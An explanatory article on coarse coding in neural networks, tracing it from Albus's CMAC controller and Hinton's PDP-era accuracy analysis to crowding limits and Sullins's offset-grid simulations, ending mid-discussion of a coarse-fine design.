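# Coarse coding and the capacity of distributed representations, from parallel distributed processing to superposition

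## Local and distributed codes before 1986

Coarse coding is a way of representing things in a network of simple computing elements. Each element responds to a broad range of things, the ranges overlap, and the combination of active elements identifies a particular thing. The engineer James Albus used the idea to control robot arms in the 1970s. Its name and its best-known defence come from Geoffrey Hinton and the Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) group, psychologists and computer scientists who published two influential volumes on neural networks in 1986. Coarse coding is attractive because a network can distinguish more things than it has elements. Hinton said from the start that this works only if few of those things are present at once. Much the same trade-off appeared in 2022 in research on the inner workings of modern neural networks, where it is called superposition.

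### A dot on a grid

A network has to register the position of a dot on a plane divided into 5 columns and 7 rows, where the dot can be in any of the 35 squares. The network consists of N units, simple computing elements that many writers call neurons. Each unit here is either on or off. A feature is anything the code can represent, in this case a dot in a particular square. F is the number of distinct features, here 35, and K is the number present at the same time. Features are sparse when their density, K/F, is low. A single dot gives a density of 1/35, a little under 3 per cent. The receptive field of a unit is the set of features that turn it on.

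The simplest scheme, a local code, gives each of the 35 squares its own unit, whose receptive field is that one square. It can represent any number of dots. Another scheme needs only 12 units, 5 for the columns and 7 for the rows, and a dot turns on one unit in each group. But two dots in different rows and columns turn on two column units and two row units, and the activity doesn't show which column goes with which row. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart call this the binding problem in *Distributed Representations*, the third chapter of the 1986 PDP volumes.

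In a distributed code, each feature turns on many units and each unit serves many features. Coarse coding is a kind of distributed code in which the units have large, overlapping receptive fields. One such code for this grid has 20 units. Their fields are rectangles of up to 4 by 4 squares, every square lies inside exactly four fields, and no two squares lie inside the same four. A dot in the third column and fourth row turns on four units, whose fields cover 16, 12, 12 and 16 squares, and the dot's square is the only one that belongs to all four fields.

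The saving comes from using each unit more often. One dot turns on 1 unit in 35 under the local code and 4 in 20 under the coarse one. Hinton and colleagues note that a two-state unit conveys 1 bit on average if it is on half the time, and much less if it is rarely on. Their formula gives about 0.19 bits for a unit that is on one time in 35 and about 0.72 bits for one that is on one time in five.

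When a continuous space replaces the squares, a feature is a point in that space, d is the number of dimensions, and r is the radius of a receptive field. Hinton and colleagues write k for d and n for N.

### Why one unit for each thing was the default

Local codes had several advantages. The wiring of a local network mirrors the structure of the knowledge in it, and Hinton and colleagues thought many people had simply assumed that parallel hardware should work that way because it seemed natural. In *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, a set of slides for a university course, Hinton adds that local codes are easy to write by hand, learn and connect to responses.

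David Rumelhart and James McClelland's model of word perception uses a local code. Hinton describes the model in *Shape Representation in Parallel Systems* (1981). It has three layers, which represent the strokes of letters, letters, and four-letter words. The letter layer has a separate unit for each of the 26 letters in each of the four positions, or 104 units in all, so the H in FISH and the H in CHIP turn on different units. This duplication is useful because an H in the fourth position should support FISH and an H in the second should support CHIP, and 104 units is a manageable number.

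A local code becomes impractical when features vary in more ways. An edge or a corner in three-dimensional space can differ in position (three numbers), orientation (three more) and size (one). Hinton assumed 100 distinguishable values for each of the seven numbers, which gives 10¹⁴ possible features of a single type. A local code needs a unit for each, and nearly all of those units are off at any moment. Hinton and colleagues object to local codes for sparse features like these, but allow that one unit per feature may be reasonable when a large share of the features is present at once.

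The other objection was about learning new concepts. A local network has to find a spare unit for each one, and if learning only changes the strengths of existing connections, that unit must already have suitable ones. Hinton and colleagues calculate the odds for a network of a million units, each with random connections to ten thousand others. A given unit has a 1 in 100 chance of being connected to any particular other unit, and so a 1 in 10¹² chance of being connected to six particular ones. The chance that any of the million units is connected to all six is therefore about one in a million. Hinton raises the same problem in his slides, asking whether the network sets aside a neuron for a big yellow Volkswagen in advance or creates one on the fly.

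Scott Fahlman and Jerome Feldman, who defended local codes, answered this objection by proposing networks in which concept units connect only indirectly, through several layers of intermediate units. These layers contain so many possible pathways that one almost certainly joins any two concepts, and the network can reserve it for them. Hinton and colleagues reply that each such link uses up several intermediate units and wastes all but one of each unit's outgoing connections. Their criticism is fair, but it concerns the resources the links use, and the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies once indirect routes are available.

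A distributed code avoids the search for a spare unit because it represents a new concept as a new pattern of activity over existing units. The network makes this pattern stable by changing many connections slightly. Choosing the pattern is the hard part, because a random one would have the wrong effects elsewhere in the network, and correcting them would disturb the knowledge already stored there. The spare-unit argument favours all distributed codes, whether or not their units are broadly tuned. The case for coarse coding in particular depends on the number of units.

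### From CMAC to the PDP chapter

The 20-unit code for the 5-by-7 grid comes from *A New Approach to Manipulator Control* (Albus, 1975), which described a controller for robot arms called CMAC, the Cerebellar Model Articulation Controller. The total of 20 comes from counting the distinct cells in the paper's worked example. Albus, who worked at the US National Bureau of Standards, thought that solving trigonometric equations for every joint was a hopeless way to get the dexterity of a squirrel or a tennis player. His controller instead looks up the answer in a table, using the state of the arm as the address.

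In Albus's table, each value of an input variable turns on a fixed number of "association cells", four in his example. Value 1 turns on cells a, b, c and d. Value 2 replaces a with e, value 3 replaces b with f, and so on, so neighbouring values share three of their four cells and values four steps apart share none. For two variables, he pairs the letters in order. Column 2 gives E, B, C and D, and row 4 gives e, f, g and d, so the active cells are Ee, Bf, Cg and Dd. Each cell has an adjustable weight, and the sum of the active cells' weights drives the motor.

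Albus wanted the overlap so that the controller would generalize. Nearby arm positions usually need nearly the same motor signal, so what the controller learns at one position should carry over to nearby positions but not to distant ones. When two nearby positions need different signals, the overlap is harmful. Albus called this problem learning interference and proposed to correct it by repeated training.

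Albus also had to deal with far more possible inputs than a memory could hold separately. Ten input variables with 30 values each give 30¹⁰ distinct inputs, about 6 × 10¹⁴, which is close to the figure that Hinton reached six years later for visual features. Albus used hash-coding, a standard computing technique that assigns the cells of a huge imaginary table pseudorandomly to a small real memory. With 2,000 real cells, 20 of them on for each input, two unrelated inputs share no cell with probability 0.818, one cell with probability 0.165, and three or more with probability 0.001. Albus judged an overlap of one cell harmless. There are about 4 × 10⁴⁷ ways to choose 20 cells out of 2,000, far more than the number of inputs. So by 1975 there was a design in which a few thousand units served a vastly larger number of inputs, although it dealt with only one input at a time, so K was always 1.

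Albus did not use the term "coarse coding", which seems to appear first in Hinton's 1981 paper, as "coarse-coding", in quotation marks and with no source. Hinton needed the method for a reason specific to vision. He held that people perceive one whole shape at a time, with its many parts represented simultaneously, and that each part needs units specific to its type, place, orientation and size. That requirement led to the figure of 10¹⁴. To reduce it, he let each unit cover a large zone of the seven-dimensional space, with overlap between zones, and showed that the number of units needed for a given precision then falls in proportion to 1/rᵈ⁻¹. As a result, he wrote, there can be "many more discriminable features than there are units".

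Hinton set two limits on the size of the zones. First, features must be sparse, so that only a few fall inside any zone at one time. Even in the small grid, a dot in column 1, row 1 and another in column 3, row 3 together turn on all four units of the square in column 2, row 2, so the network's activity is the same whether or not a third dot is there. Second, a feature's effects on the rest of the network must be roughly the average of its neighbours' effects. Albus had assumed almost the same thing about motor signals.

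Hinton seems more likely to have shared a source with Albus than to have taken the idea from him. Hinton's 25 references do not include Albus, but they do include Frank Rosenblatt's book on the perceptron, an early trainable network, and Albus explicitly built CMAC as a modified perceptron. The missing citation is weak evidence either way.

Hinton cited Feldman on the use of direct connections between units. Feldman and Dana Ballard published "Connectionist Models and Their Properties" in 1982, after circulating a draft in 1981. McClelland (1988) traces the phrase "connectionist models" to Feldman and to this joint paper, though the earlier draft leaves a little doubt about who used it first. The LibreTexts chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations* cites the paper, together with the PDP chapter, for the notion of a coarse code. Yet Feldman and Ballard represented image features locally,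 with explicit units for the values of each parameter. Builders of local networks could evidently also use coarse coding when they were short of units.

Hinton then wrote a technical report, *Distributed Representations* (1984), which became the PDP chapter, with McClelland and Rumelhart as co-authors. According to a passage quoted in a forum discussion, *Distributed Representations (1984) by Hinton*, he treated the choice of a good pattern for each item as a learning problem equivalent to finding the regularities of the domain, and set it aside. The chapter keeps the 1981 model of coarse coding almost intact, with randomly placed zones of equal radius and the same two limits. It fixes the number of units and finds the accuracy, A, whereas in 1981 Hinton fixed the precision and found the number of units needed. A is the number of different activity patterns produced as one feature moves a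 standard distance. The chapter also extends coarse coding to items that do not lie in a space.

### Two claims under one name

With that extension, "coarse coding" came to cover two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a group of units can locate a single feature more precisely than any one unit's receptive field allows. The second is that N units can represent more than N distinct items (F > N). Both are true of the 5-by-7 grid, where 20 units with fields of a dozen squares or more can locate a dot to a single square out of 35. Hinton's 1981 paper also treats the two claims as one, since its remark about more features than units is the conclusion of an argument about locating points.

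A code with wide, overlapping fields can be precise without saving units, as an example in Albus's paper shows. For a single variable with nine values, he uses 12 cells, most of which respond to three or four neighbouring values. The active cells identify the value exactly, so precision is finer than the fields, but a local code would need only nine units. This is consistent with Hinton's formula, in which rᵈ⁻¹ equals 1 for any radius r when the number of dimensions d is 1. Wide fields save units only when there are two or more dimensions.

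A code can just as easily represent many items without precision. With 20 units, there are 4,845 possible sets of four, so each of several thousand arbitrary symbols can have its own set. F can therefore be far larger than N, but no symbol lies "between" two others, so it makes no sense to ask how finely the code locates one. Hinton and colleagues include this case by treating a set of items as the equivalent of a receptive field. Each unit stands for a set, and the active units together identify the item that belongs to all their sets.

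They are only partly right that in such domains "the efficiency arguments are the same". A busier unit still conveys more information, but the geometric argument does not carry over because a collection of symbols has no radius to enlarge. They instead ask that membership in one set imply something about membership in others, so that the connections can express the regularity. A random assignment of symbols to units does not provide this.

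The claim about numbers is easy to accept if only one symbol is ever present, since 20 two-state units have over a million possible states. It becomes interesting when the same units must hold several symbols at once. Rosenfeld and Touretzky (1988), in *Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories and Their Properties*, studied such memories, in which items stored simultaneously have overlapping codes. They describe a memory by its size, the number of symbols it can represent and its capacity, none of which is a distance.

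## The 1986 argument that larger receptive fields give finer accuracy

Suppose a network has 1,000 units to register the position of a dot on a square. Hinton and colleagues consider three ways to use them: a group of units for each coordinate, one unit for each small patch of the square, or units with large, overlapping fields. They compare the schemes by accuracy (A), measured as the dot travels a standard distance, which here is one side of the square. The chapter gives only proportions, but the numbers for 1,000 units are easy to work out.

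### Separate units for x and y

The scheme that needs the fewest units for a given accuracy assigns 500 units to the x-coordinate and 500 to the y-coordinate. Each unit covers one narrow interval. A dot turns on one unit in each group, so the network can distinguish 500 positions along each side. Accuracy grows in proportion to N, the number of units, because doubling N halves the width of each interval.

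A second dot brings back the binding problem of the rows and columns in the 5-by-7 grid. Sullins (1985), in *Value Cell Encoding Strategies*, calculated that if K points in d dimensions share no coordinates, the active units are consistent with Kᵈ points, all but K of them false. Three dots on a plane therefore leave nine candidates, six of them false, and two features in a six-dimensional space leave 64, of which 62 are false.

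There is also a problem with a single dot. Suppose the network should respond to a dot at (x₁, y₁) or (x₂, y₂), but not at (x₁, y₂) or (x₂, y₁). A response unit adds up the weights of its connections from the active units and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. The weights for x₁ and y₁ must therefore add up to more than the threshold, and so must those for x₂ and y₂, but the weights for x₁ and y₂ must not, and neither must those for x₂ and y₁. Added together, the first two totals must exceed twice the threshold and the last two must not. No choice of weights can meet both conditions, because both sums contain the same four weights.

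An ordinary computer avoids both problems by storing a record for each dot, with the two coordinates side by side in memory. Hinton warned in 1981 that most simulations did something like this. They kept data only for the few features present and applied one general procedure to the numbers, which hid "a very real problem for truly parallel systems". In a truly parallel system, the knowledge of how features affect each other is in the connections between units, so it seems that a unit for every possible feature must always be present. Sullins also objected that searching a list takes longer as the list grows, whereas a parallel network can consult any of its units in a single step.

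### One unit for each place

The second scheme is the local code, with one unit for each small zone of the square. A thousand units cover a grid of about 32 by 32 zones. Two dots now turn on two units, each standing for one combination of x and y, so the binding problem disappears. A response unit can also have a strong connection from the unit for any zone it should respond to, and none from the others.

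But accuracy falls from 500 positions along a side to 32. In general, the accuracy of a local code with N units in d dimensions grows only as the dth root of N. Doubling the accuracy takes four times as many units on a plane and 64 times as many in six dimensions, where even a million units give ten values for each dimension.

Hinton and colleagues blamed this waste on units that are rarely on, and the bits per unit given earlier for the small grid come from their formula. A two-state unit that is on with probability p conveys on average

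−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

When p is 0.01, each unit conveys only about 0.08 bits, so it takes about twelve such units to convey as much as one that is on half the time. In the local grid of 1,000 squares, p is 0.001 and each unit conveys about 0.011 bits.

The argument for units that are active more often is valid but incomplete, because the number of bits calculated for each unit is only an upper limit on what it contributes. Units with overlapping fields tend to be active together, so each one partly repeats what its neighbours convey, and the total information is less than the sum of the bits for each unit.

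The argument also gives no reason to prefer wide fields over other ways of keeping units active. The case for wide fields in particular depends on geometry. Twenty units could hold the dot's two coordinates as ten-digit binary numbers. Each unit would be on half the time, and the network could distinguish 1,024 positions along each side, twice as many as the X and Y groups can with 1,000 units. But this code would be awkward to use. Positions 511 and 512 are next to each other yet differ in all ten binary digits, so what the network learned about one would not carry over to the other. If two dots appeared at once, their digits would be mixed together. Hinton acknowledges in his lecture slides that having every unit on half the time might be inefficient for other purposes, such as associating responses with representations.

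### Counting the boundaries

The third scheme gives each unit a circular zone of radius r. The zones overlap, and their centres are placed uniformly at random over the square. A dot turns on every unit whose zone contains it. As the dot moves in a straight line from one side of the square to the other, the pattern of active units changes each time the dot enters or leaves a zone. Hinton and colleagues therefore find the accuracy by counting the zone boundaries that the line crosses.

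The line passes through a zone if the zone's centre is less than r away from it. On a square with sides of length 1, the centres that qualify lie in a strip of length 1 and width 2r, which has an area of 2r. Since there are N centres in a total area of 1, the strip contains about 2rN of them. The line crosses the boundary of each of these zones twice, once on the way in and once on the way out, so

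A ≈ 4Nr.

Doubling the radius of the zones doubles the accuracy. Wider zones have longer boundaries, so a line across the square crosses more boundaries, though no single boundary is any sharper.

In three dimensions the zones are spheres, and the centres that qualify lie in a tube of radius r around the line. The tube's cross-section has an area of πr², so the number of zones crossed now grows with the square of the radius. The same reasoning works in a space of d dimensions, where the "tube" has a cross-section of d − 1 dimensions and a size proportional to rᵈ⁻¹. The length of the line stays fixed, which gives the general result:

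A ∝ N·rᵈ⁻¹.

For example, Hinton and colleagues treat an edge that stops at a definite point in three-dimensional space as a six-dimensional feature. Here d − 1 is 5, so doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵, or 32. With a million units in a six-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a line through the middle crosses about 53 zones if their radius is 0.1 and about 1,680 if it is 0.2. A local code with the same number of units distinguishes ten positions along the line.

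Counting boundaries also explains why wide zones save no units in one dimension. Each zone is a segment of a line, and widening it moves its two ends further apart without adding any, so N units still give at most 2N boundaries. The advantage of wide zones comes entirely from the dimensions perpendicular to the direction of movement. A zone that extends further in those dimensions can register the movement of points that a smaller zone with the same centre would miss.

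In his slides, Hinton explains the same result in terms of total boundary. Each two-state unit has a boundary surface between the points that turn it on and the points that do not, and dividing the space finely takes a lot of surface. The surface of one zone is proportional to rᵈ⁻¹, so a few large zones can supply as much surface as many small ones. This accounts for the saving in units he found in 1981. Sullins, who credits Hinton's 1981 paper with the first analysis of the method's efficiency, gives the same saving for cube-shaped zones on regular grids. The exponent therefore does not depend on circles or random placement.

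### A thousand units on a square

If the 1,000 units have zones of radius 0.05, each zone is 0.1 wide, about three times the width of a cell in the 32-by-32 grid. A line across the square passes through about 100 zones and crosses about 200 boundaries, so the pattern of active units changes every 0.005 on average. The pattern therefore gives the dot's position about six times more finely than the local grid does, although each unit alone is much less precise. Each zone covers 0.00785 of the square's area, so a dot turns on about eight units.

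| Use of 1,000 units | Units on for one dot | Positions along a side |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y groups | 2 | 500 |
| Local grid | 1 | about 32 |
| Coarse code, r = 0.05 | about 8 | about 200 |
| Coarse code, r = 0.1 | about 31 | about 400 |

Counting regions of the square shows the difference just as clearly. Neighbouring points that turn on the same units form a region, and 1,000 circles of radius 0.05 cut the square into roughly 31,000 regions, compared with 1,000 in the local grid. Identifying one region in 31,000 takes about 15 bits, while identifying one square in 1,000 takes about 10. If the bits of the individual units added up, the coarse code would convey about 66 bits, so most of the information in its units is redundant. Hinton and colleagues were right that a code is more efficient when its units are active more often, but the information formula alone would greatly overstate the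 gain.

The X and Y groups are still more accurate than a coarse code with a radius of 0.05. For one dot, the coarse code matches their accuracy only when the radius reaches 0.125 and a dot turns on about 49 units. However, the coarse code partly solves the binding problem. Two dots more than 0.1 apart cannot fall in the same zone of radius 0.05, so they turn on two separate groups of units, and each group ties an x to a y. A response unit can also have strong connections from the units around two chosen points and none from elsewhere. Coarse coding is thus a compromise between the X and Y groups, which are accurate but cannot bind, and the local grid, which binds but is inaccurate. It has an advantage over the local grid even for a single dot, but the reason to prefer it to the X and Y groups is that the network may have to handle more than one dot or respond to particular combinations of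 coordinates.

Hinton and colleagues also point out that the accuracy of a coarse code is proportional to N, which is much better than the dth root of N for a local code. However, this comparison keeps the radius of the coarse zones fixed, so they overlap more as units are added, whereas the zones of a local code must shrink. With 10,000 units and a radius of 0.05, the accuracy rises to 2,000 positions along a side, but each dot turns on about 79 units instead of eight.

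If the zones shrink so that each dot still turns on about eight units, the accuracy of the coarse code also grows only as the square root of N, so it stays about six times that of the local grid. If M is the average number of units that a dot turns on, the accuracy in the plane is A ≈ 2.3√(NM). In d dimensions, it is proportional to N^(1/d) · M^((d − 1)/d). A coarse code therefore improves faster than a local one only if the overlap increases with the number of units. Hinton and colleagues' version of the comparison is still the natural one if something other than N sets the size of the zones. In their account, the spacing between features present at the same time sets it.

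### What the derivation assumes

The calculation assumes that each unit is noiseless and either on or off, so a change in one unit is enough to mark a new position. Hinton and colleagues say that similar arguments apply to units with several levels of activity, as long as the levels are not infinitely fine. Otherwise a single unit could hold unlimited information in its exact level, and the number of units would not matter. They suggest that a unit that sends out discrete impulses with a probability that depends on its activation has about the precision that real neural circuitry can achieve. Their formula leaves out this randomness, but noise affects how wide the fields should be.

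Because the zones are placed at random, the steps between one pattern and the next vary in size, and A is an average. If the 200 crossings in the example fall like independent random points, the widest gap between neighbors will typically be about 0.03, which is close to the width of a square in the local grid. The coarse code is therefore six times finer than the local grid on average, but hardly finer where the gap is widest. Regularly spaced zones would even out the steps without changing the exponent.

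The zones must also be dense enough to overlap. If a dot enters and leaves a zone without crossing another boundary in between, the network returns to its earlier pattern, and the count of different patterns is one too high. Hinton and colleagues say this effect is negligible when many zones contain each point. In the example, it affects only about one zone in 400. Much smaller zones can also leave gaps where a dot turns on no unit. A thousand randomly placed circles, each with the area of a grid square, leave about 37 per cent of the square uncovered. With a radius of 0.05, they leave less than a tenth of a per cent uncovered.

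The argument assumes equal radii only for simplicity. If the radii differ, each zone contributes boundary crossings in proportion to its own rᵈ⁻¹, so the largest zones contribute the most. But the zones must stay small compared with the whole space. If a zone extends beyond the edge, part of its boundary lies outside, where no dot can cross it. If a zone contains the whole square, its unit is always on and gives no information about the dot's position. Hinton and colleagues regard this limit as unimportant in practice, because crowding among the features causes problems before the zones get that large.

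The last assumption is that only one feature is present. The result is most vulnerable here, because every increase in r that makes one dot's position more precise also makes two dots more likely to share units. For a single feature and noiseless units, Hinton and colleagues were right to call the idea that larger zones must be sloppier "entirely wrong", but the formula alone does not show that the idea is wrong under other conditions.

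Wide fields also have a benefit that the formula leaves out. Hinton notes in his slides that an accurate code made of many inaccurate units would be very robust against hardware failure. If a unit in the local grid fails, no unit responds to a dot in its square, whereas a dot in the zone of a failed coarse unit still turns on about seven others, and the network loses only the boundary that the failed unit provided.

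### Large receptive fields in the visual system

Parts of the visual cortex contain retinotopic maps, in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the retina. Cells in these maps that respond to complex features often have fairly large receptive fields. Researchers usually interpreted these cells as a first step towards translation invariance, the ability to recognise a feature regardless of its position. Hinton and colleagues used their formula to propose that the large fields might instead serve to locate the feature accurately.

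In his slides, Hinton extends the idea to orientation and size. Further from the retina, receptive fields become larger and the patterns that activate the cells become more complicated. He writes that most neuroscientists interpret this as growing invariance, but that a system would also need these changes to represent the properties of complex features precisely. The visual system needs this precision, he argues, to judge whether the parts of an object are in the right spatial relationship, since an eye and a mouth in only roughly the right places do not make a normal face.

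The two interpretations conflict less than they appear to. A single cell with a large field responds almost identically wherever a feature falls in that field, but a group of such cells can still determine the feature's position from which combination of them is active. The size of the fields therefore cannot show which function they serve, because that depends on how later cells use the group. A later cell that responds if any cell in the group is active discards the position, while one that responds only to a particular combination preserves it.

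Hinton and colleagues mention one piece of behavioural evidence: in many geometric visual illusions, features affect each other's appearance over distances much greater than people's uncertainty about where a feature is. They say this is just what one would expect if the brain used coarse coding to represent complex features accurately. The illusions suggest that wide interactions and precise perception coexist. They are weaker evidence that wide interactions produce the precision, since large receptive fields that served some other purpose could also allow distant features to interact.

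Later work addressed the same puzzle with more specific models. Recordings from several species had shown that many neurons involved in locating objects have large receptive fields, which seemed to conflict with how precisely the animals behave. Eurich and Schwegler (1997), in *Coarse coding*, assumed that these neurons use coarse coding and calculated the precision of a whole group as a function of field size. They found that particularly large fields gave high precision. They call this precision "resolution", but it describes how precisely an object can be located, so it corresponds to accuracy in Hinton's sense.

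A companion paper with the same main title, *Coarse coding*, applies the calculation to salamanders that catch prey by shooting out their tongues, which requires knowing the prey's direction and distance. The paper derives the number of neurons needed to determine the direction, and uses simulated neural networks to study how the salamander turns towards its prey and how far it projects its tongue. High precision required large receptive fields in every case. These results support Hinton's proposal about what large fields could do, but they cannot show that the salamander's brain or the visual cortex uses coarse coding, because the models assume it.

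## How crowded features defeat coarse coding

Hinton and colleagues give several reasons to limit the size of receptive fields, even though the formula A ∝ N·rᵈ⁻¹, taken alone, implies that they should be as large as possible. The main reason is that a network usually has to represent more than one feature at a time, and large fields blur features that lie close together.

### Accuracy at the cost of resolution

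In his slides, Hinton describes the problem as sacrificing resolution for accuracy. Resolution is how close two points can be before the network can no longer tell them apart, while accuracy concerns a single moving point.

In the earlier network of 1,000 units with fields of radius 0.05, the pattern of active units changes every 0.005 on average as a single dot moves across the square. But two dots 0.02 apart, four times that distance, share about three quarters of their units, and a third dot halfway between them would activate an additional unit only about one time in a hundred. The network can therefore locate a single dot precisely but usually cannot distinguish these two dots from three.

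Hinton and colleagues' rule of thumb is that fields should be roughly as wide as the gaps between features present at the same time.

The rule fits the argument about busy units quite well on a plane. If dots lie at random positions, a field as wide as their average spacing contains about 0.8 dots on average. Each unit is then on about 54 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent at which it conveys the most information.

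Wide fields are harmful when features are dense. Suppose each square of a grid has an even chance of containing a dot. Under a local code, each unit is on half the time and conveys 1 bit. A unit whose field covers four squares is off only when all four are empty, which happens one time in 16. It therefore conveys about 0.34 bits. Hinton and colleagues conclude that if a local code would keep its units active about half the time, coarse coding can only do harm. Rosenfeld and Touretzky, in *Scaling Properties of Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories*, likewise recommend local codes for memories that are not sparse.

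Crowding is still a problem for neuroscientists trying to explain how the brain locates things. In *Signal Switching May Enhance Processing Power of the Brain*, Groh, Schmehl and colleagues (2024) note that the peak of activity across many neurons with overlapping fields can give the position of one stimulus, but that it is not obvious how such a scheme would give the positions of several. They compare it to a low-resolution camera, which shows a single dot on a plain background fairly well but loses the detail of a busier scene.

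### How much accuracy K features leave

Hinton and colleagues state the spacing rule only in words. It is a short step to combine it with their accuracy formula, although neither their chapter nor Sullins's report does so. If K features are evenly spaced in a d-dimensional space with sides of length 1, each has 1/K of the volume to itself, so neighbours are about K^(−1/d) apart. The rule then limits r to the order of K^(−1/d), and the accuracy formula becomes

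A ∝ N · K^(−(d − 1)/d).

For 1,000 units on a plane, ignoring constants, the accuracy A is about 316 with 10 dots present, 100 with 100 dots, and 32 with 1,000. Quadrupling the number of dots halves the accuracy. When the number of dots K reaches the number of units N, the formula reduces to N^(1/d), the accuracy of a local code, so coarse coding no longer has any advantage.

Restoring the constants changes the numbers but not the pattern. If the diameter of the fields equals the spacing of the dots, r is 1/(2√K) on a plane, and A ≈ 4Nr becomes 2N/√K. With 100 dots, the radius is 0.05 and there are 200 positions along a side, as in the network above. With 16 dots, there are 500 positions, as many as the X and Y groups provide, but those groups cannot bind even two dots. With 1,000 dots, there are 63 positions, apparently twice as many as in the local grid, but circles that small leave about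 46 per cent of the square uncovered. Coarse coding probably stops being worthwhile somewhat before K reaches N, which fits the warning about units that are already on half the time.

Extra dimensions leave more room between features. A hundred evenly spaced points are about 0.1 apart in a unit square but about 0.46 apart in a six-dimensional unit cube, so the fields can be much wider in the cube. However, accuracy also falls faster as features are added, because the exponent (d − 1)/d approaches 1 as d increases. In one dimension the exponent is zero, so the number of features doesn't affect A. This is expected, since wide fields don't improve accuracy in one dimension.

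Real features are rarely so evenly spaced. Among 100 dots at random positions on the square, the average distance from a dot to its nearest neighbour is about 0.05, half what it would be if the dots were evenly spaced, and the closest pair is usually less than 0.01 apart. Fields that suit the typical gap will therefore fail to distinguish some of the dots.

### Offset grids and false points

Sullins wanted to know how often such confusion occurs. He thought this was very hard to calculate, because nobody had solved the general problem of how likely irregular shapes are to overlap in more than one dimension. So he ran simulations, using regular grids instead of randomly placed circles.

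A fine grid with G cells per side has Gᵈ cells. Sullins, who writes N for G and k for d, replaces it with D coarse grids, whose cells are each D fine cells wide. Each grid is shifted diagonally by one fine cell from the one before. A coarse grid has (G/D)ᵈ cells, so D of them need

D · (G/D)ᵈ = Gᵈ/Dᵈ⁻¹ units.

In his slides, Hinton describes a code that uses three coarse grids on a plane instead of one fine grid. Each coarse grid has a ninth as many cells as the fine one, so the code needs a third as many units. For example, a fine grid of 9 by 9 cells needs 81 units, while the three coarse grids need 27, not counting the extra cells at the edges of the shifted grids.

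For example, the fine cell in column 4, row 4, counting from 0, lies in one coarse cell of each grid. That coarse cell covers columns and rows 3 to 5 in the first grid, 2 to 4 in the second, and 4 to 6 in the third. Only the fine cell (4, 4) lies in all three. To recover a point, Sullins lets each active coarse cell vote for every fine cell inside it. A fine cell that receives a vote from all three grids counts as occupied.

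Sullins illustrates the danger with three points that together turn on every coarse cell of a fourth point that is absent. For example, a point at (5, 3) turns on the coarse cell containing (4, 4) in the first grid, a point at (2, 2) does so in the second, and a point at (6, 6) does so in the third. The fine cell (4, 4) therefore receives three votes even though it is empty. The empty cells (3, 3), (4, 3), (5, 4) and (5, 5) also receive three votes, so the three real points look like eight. When the items are arbitrary symbols instead of points, Rosenfeld and Touretzky call one that falsely appears to be present a ghost.

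Units whose activity reflects the number of features in their zones would do better than units that are only on or off. Hinton said in 1981 that overlap is not fatal with such units. The 1986 chapter makes a weaker claim, allowing for a few nearby points but not many. In the example, counting removes all five false points, because each grid registers three points and no other set of three fine cells would produce the same counts.

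But counting doesn't always work, even for two points. Points at (0, 1) and (1, 2) give the same counts in all three grids as points at (1, 1) and (0, 2). This is the binding problem again, on the scale of a coarse cell. The counts are consistent with columns 0 and 1 and rows 1 and 2, but don't determine which column goes with which row.

### How many points the grids could hold

Sullins tested values of G from 4 to 128, in two to eight dimensions, with coarse cells from √G to G/2 fine cells wide. For each setting, he made 50 runs and kept doubling the number of points until at least five runs produced an error. His computer did not have enough memory to rebuild the whole fine grid and look for false points, so he counted an error whenever two points shared any coarse cell.

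The table gives four of his results for G = 128, with the number of units calculated from the formula above.

| Dimensions (d) | Width of coarse cells (D) | Units in the coarse grids | Points that caused errors in at least 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | about 1,500 | 4 |
| 2 | 64 | 256 | 2 |
| 8 | 11 | about 3.7 billion | 2,048 |
| 8 | 64 | 16,384 | 8 |

With cells 64 wide on a plane, the code failed with only two points, the fewest possible, since a single point has nothing to clash with. The eight-dimensional code with cells 11 wide handled far more points, but it also had billions of units and an enormous space in which to spread the points out.

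The last column gives the loads at which errors became common, so safe loads are lower. These figures are approximate. Sullins doubled the number of points each time, so the true threshold could be little more than half the figure given, and five failures in 50 runs are compatible with an error rate of about 3 to 22 per cent.

They look very low compared with what the spacing rule allows. On a plane with cells 11 wide, each coarse grid has about 135 cells, so the rule would allow roughly 135 evenly spaced points, yet Sullins found errors with four. Most of the difference comes from his all-or-nothing test, in which a run fails whether it has one close pair or a thousand. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of points, and 2,048 points form about 2.1 million pairs.

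If the points fall at random, the number that fit without a clash should therefore grow only as the square root of the number of coarse cells, or (G/D)^(d/2). Sullins's simulation results come fairly close to this. For cells 11 wide, each extra dimension should multiply the number of points by about 3.4. In the simulations, the number rises from 4 in two dimensions to 2,048 in eight, an average factor of 2.8 per dimension.

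The test also misjudges some individual cases. With three grids, the neighbouring points (3, 3) and (4, 3) share two coarse cells, which Sullins would count as an error, but the votes identify those two points and no others. The points (5, 3), (2, 2) and (6, 6) share no coarse cells, so they would pass his test even though they create five false points. The figures probably understate how well coarse coding works for any use that can tolerate a few merged neighbours among many points, but they do not guarantee that smaller numbers of points are free of errors.

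Sullins reports that coarse cells worked well with the Hough transform, a method of finding lines and other shapes in an image, in which each piece of an edge votes for all the lines it could belong to. He says a system for two-dimensional image recognition used coarse cells √G wide and saved a factor of √G in units, without significant loss of accuracy. When G is 128, √G is about 11, the same width at which four points caused errors in his simulations. He attributes the difference to the Hough transform's resistance to noise. A real line collects votes from many pieces of edge, so a few stray votes from overlapping cells matter little. Sullins gives no measurements for this system, but its reported accuracy is a good reason not to treat the thresholds from his simulations as limits on every use of coarse coding.

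### Fine axes joined by a coarse grid

Sullins compared coarse coding with a "coarse-fine" design, which also saves units. Each coordinate has its own group of G fine units, like the X and Y groups, and these supply the accuracy. A single coarse grid links the groups, with each cell connecting a range on one axis to a range on each of the others. The design needs dG + (G/D)ᵈ units. On a plane with G = 128 and D = 11, that is about 390, roughly a quarter of what the offset grids need.

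Sullins did not simulate this design. He calculated its errors with a standard formula for balls that land at random in a set of urns:

expected errors = K(K − 1)/2 · p · (1 − p)^(K − 2), where p = (D/G)ᵈ.

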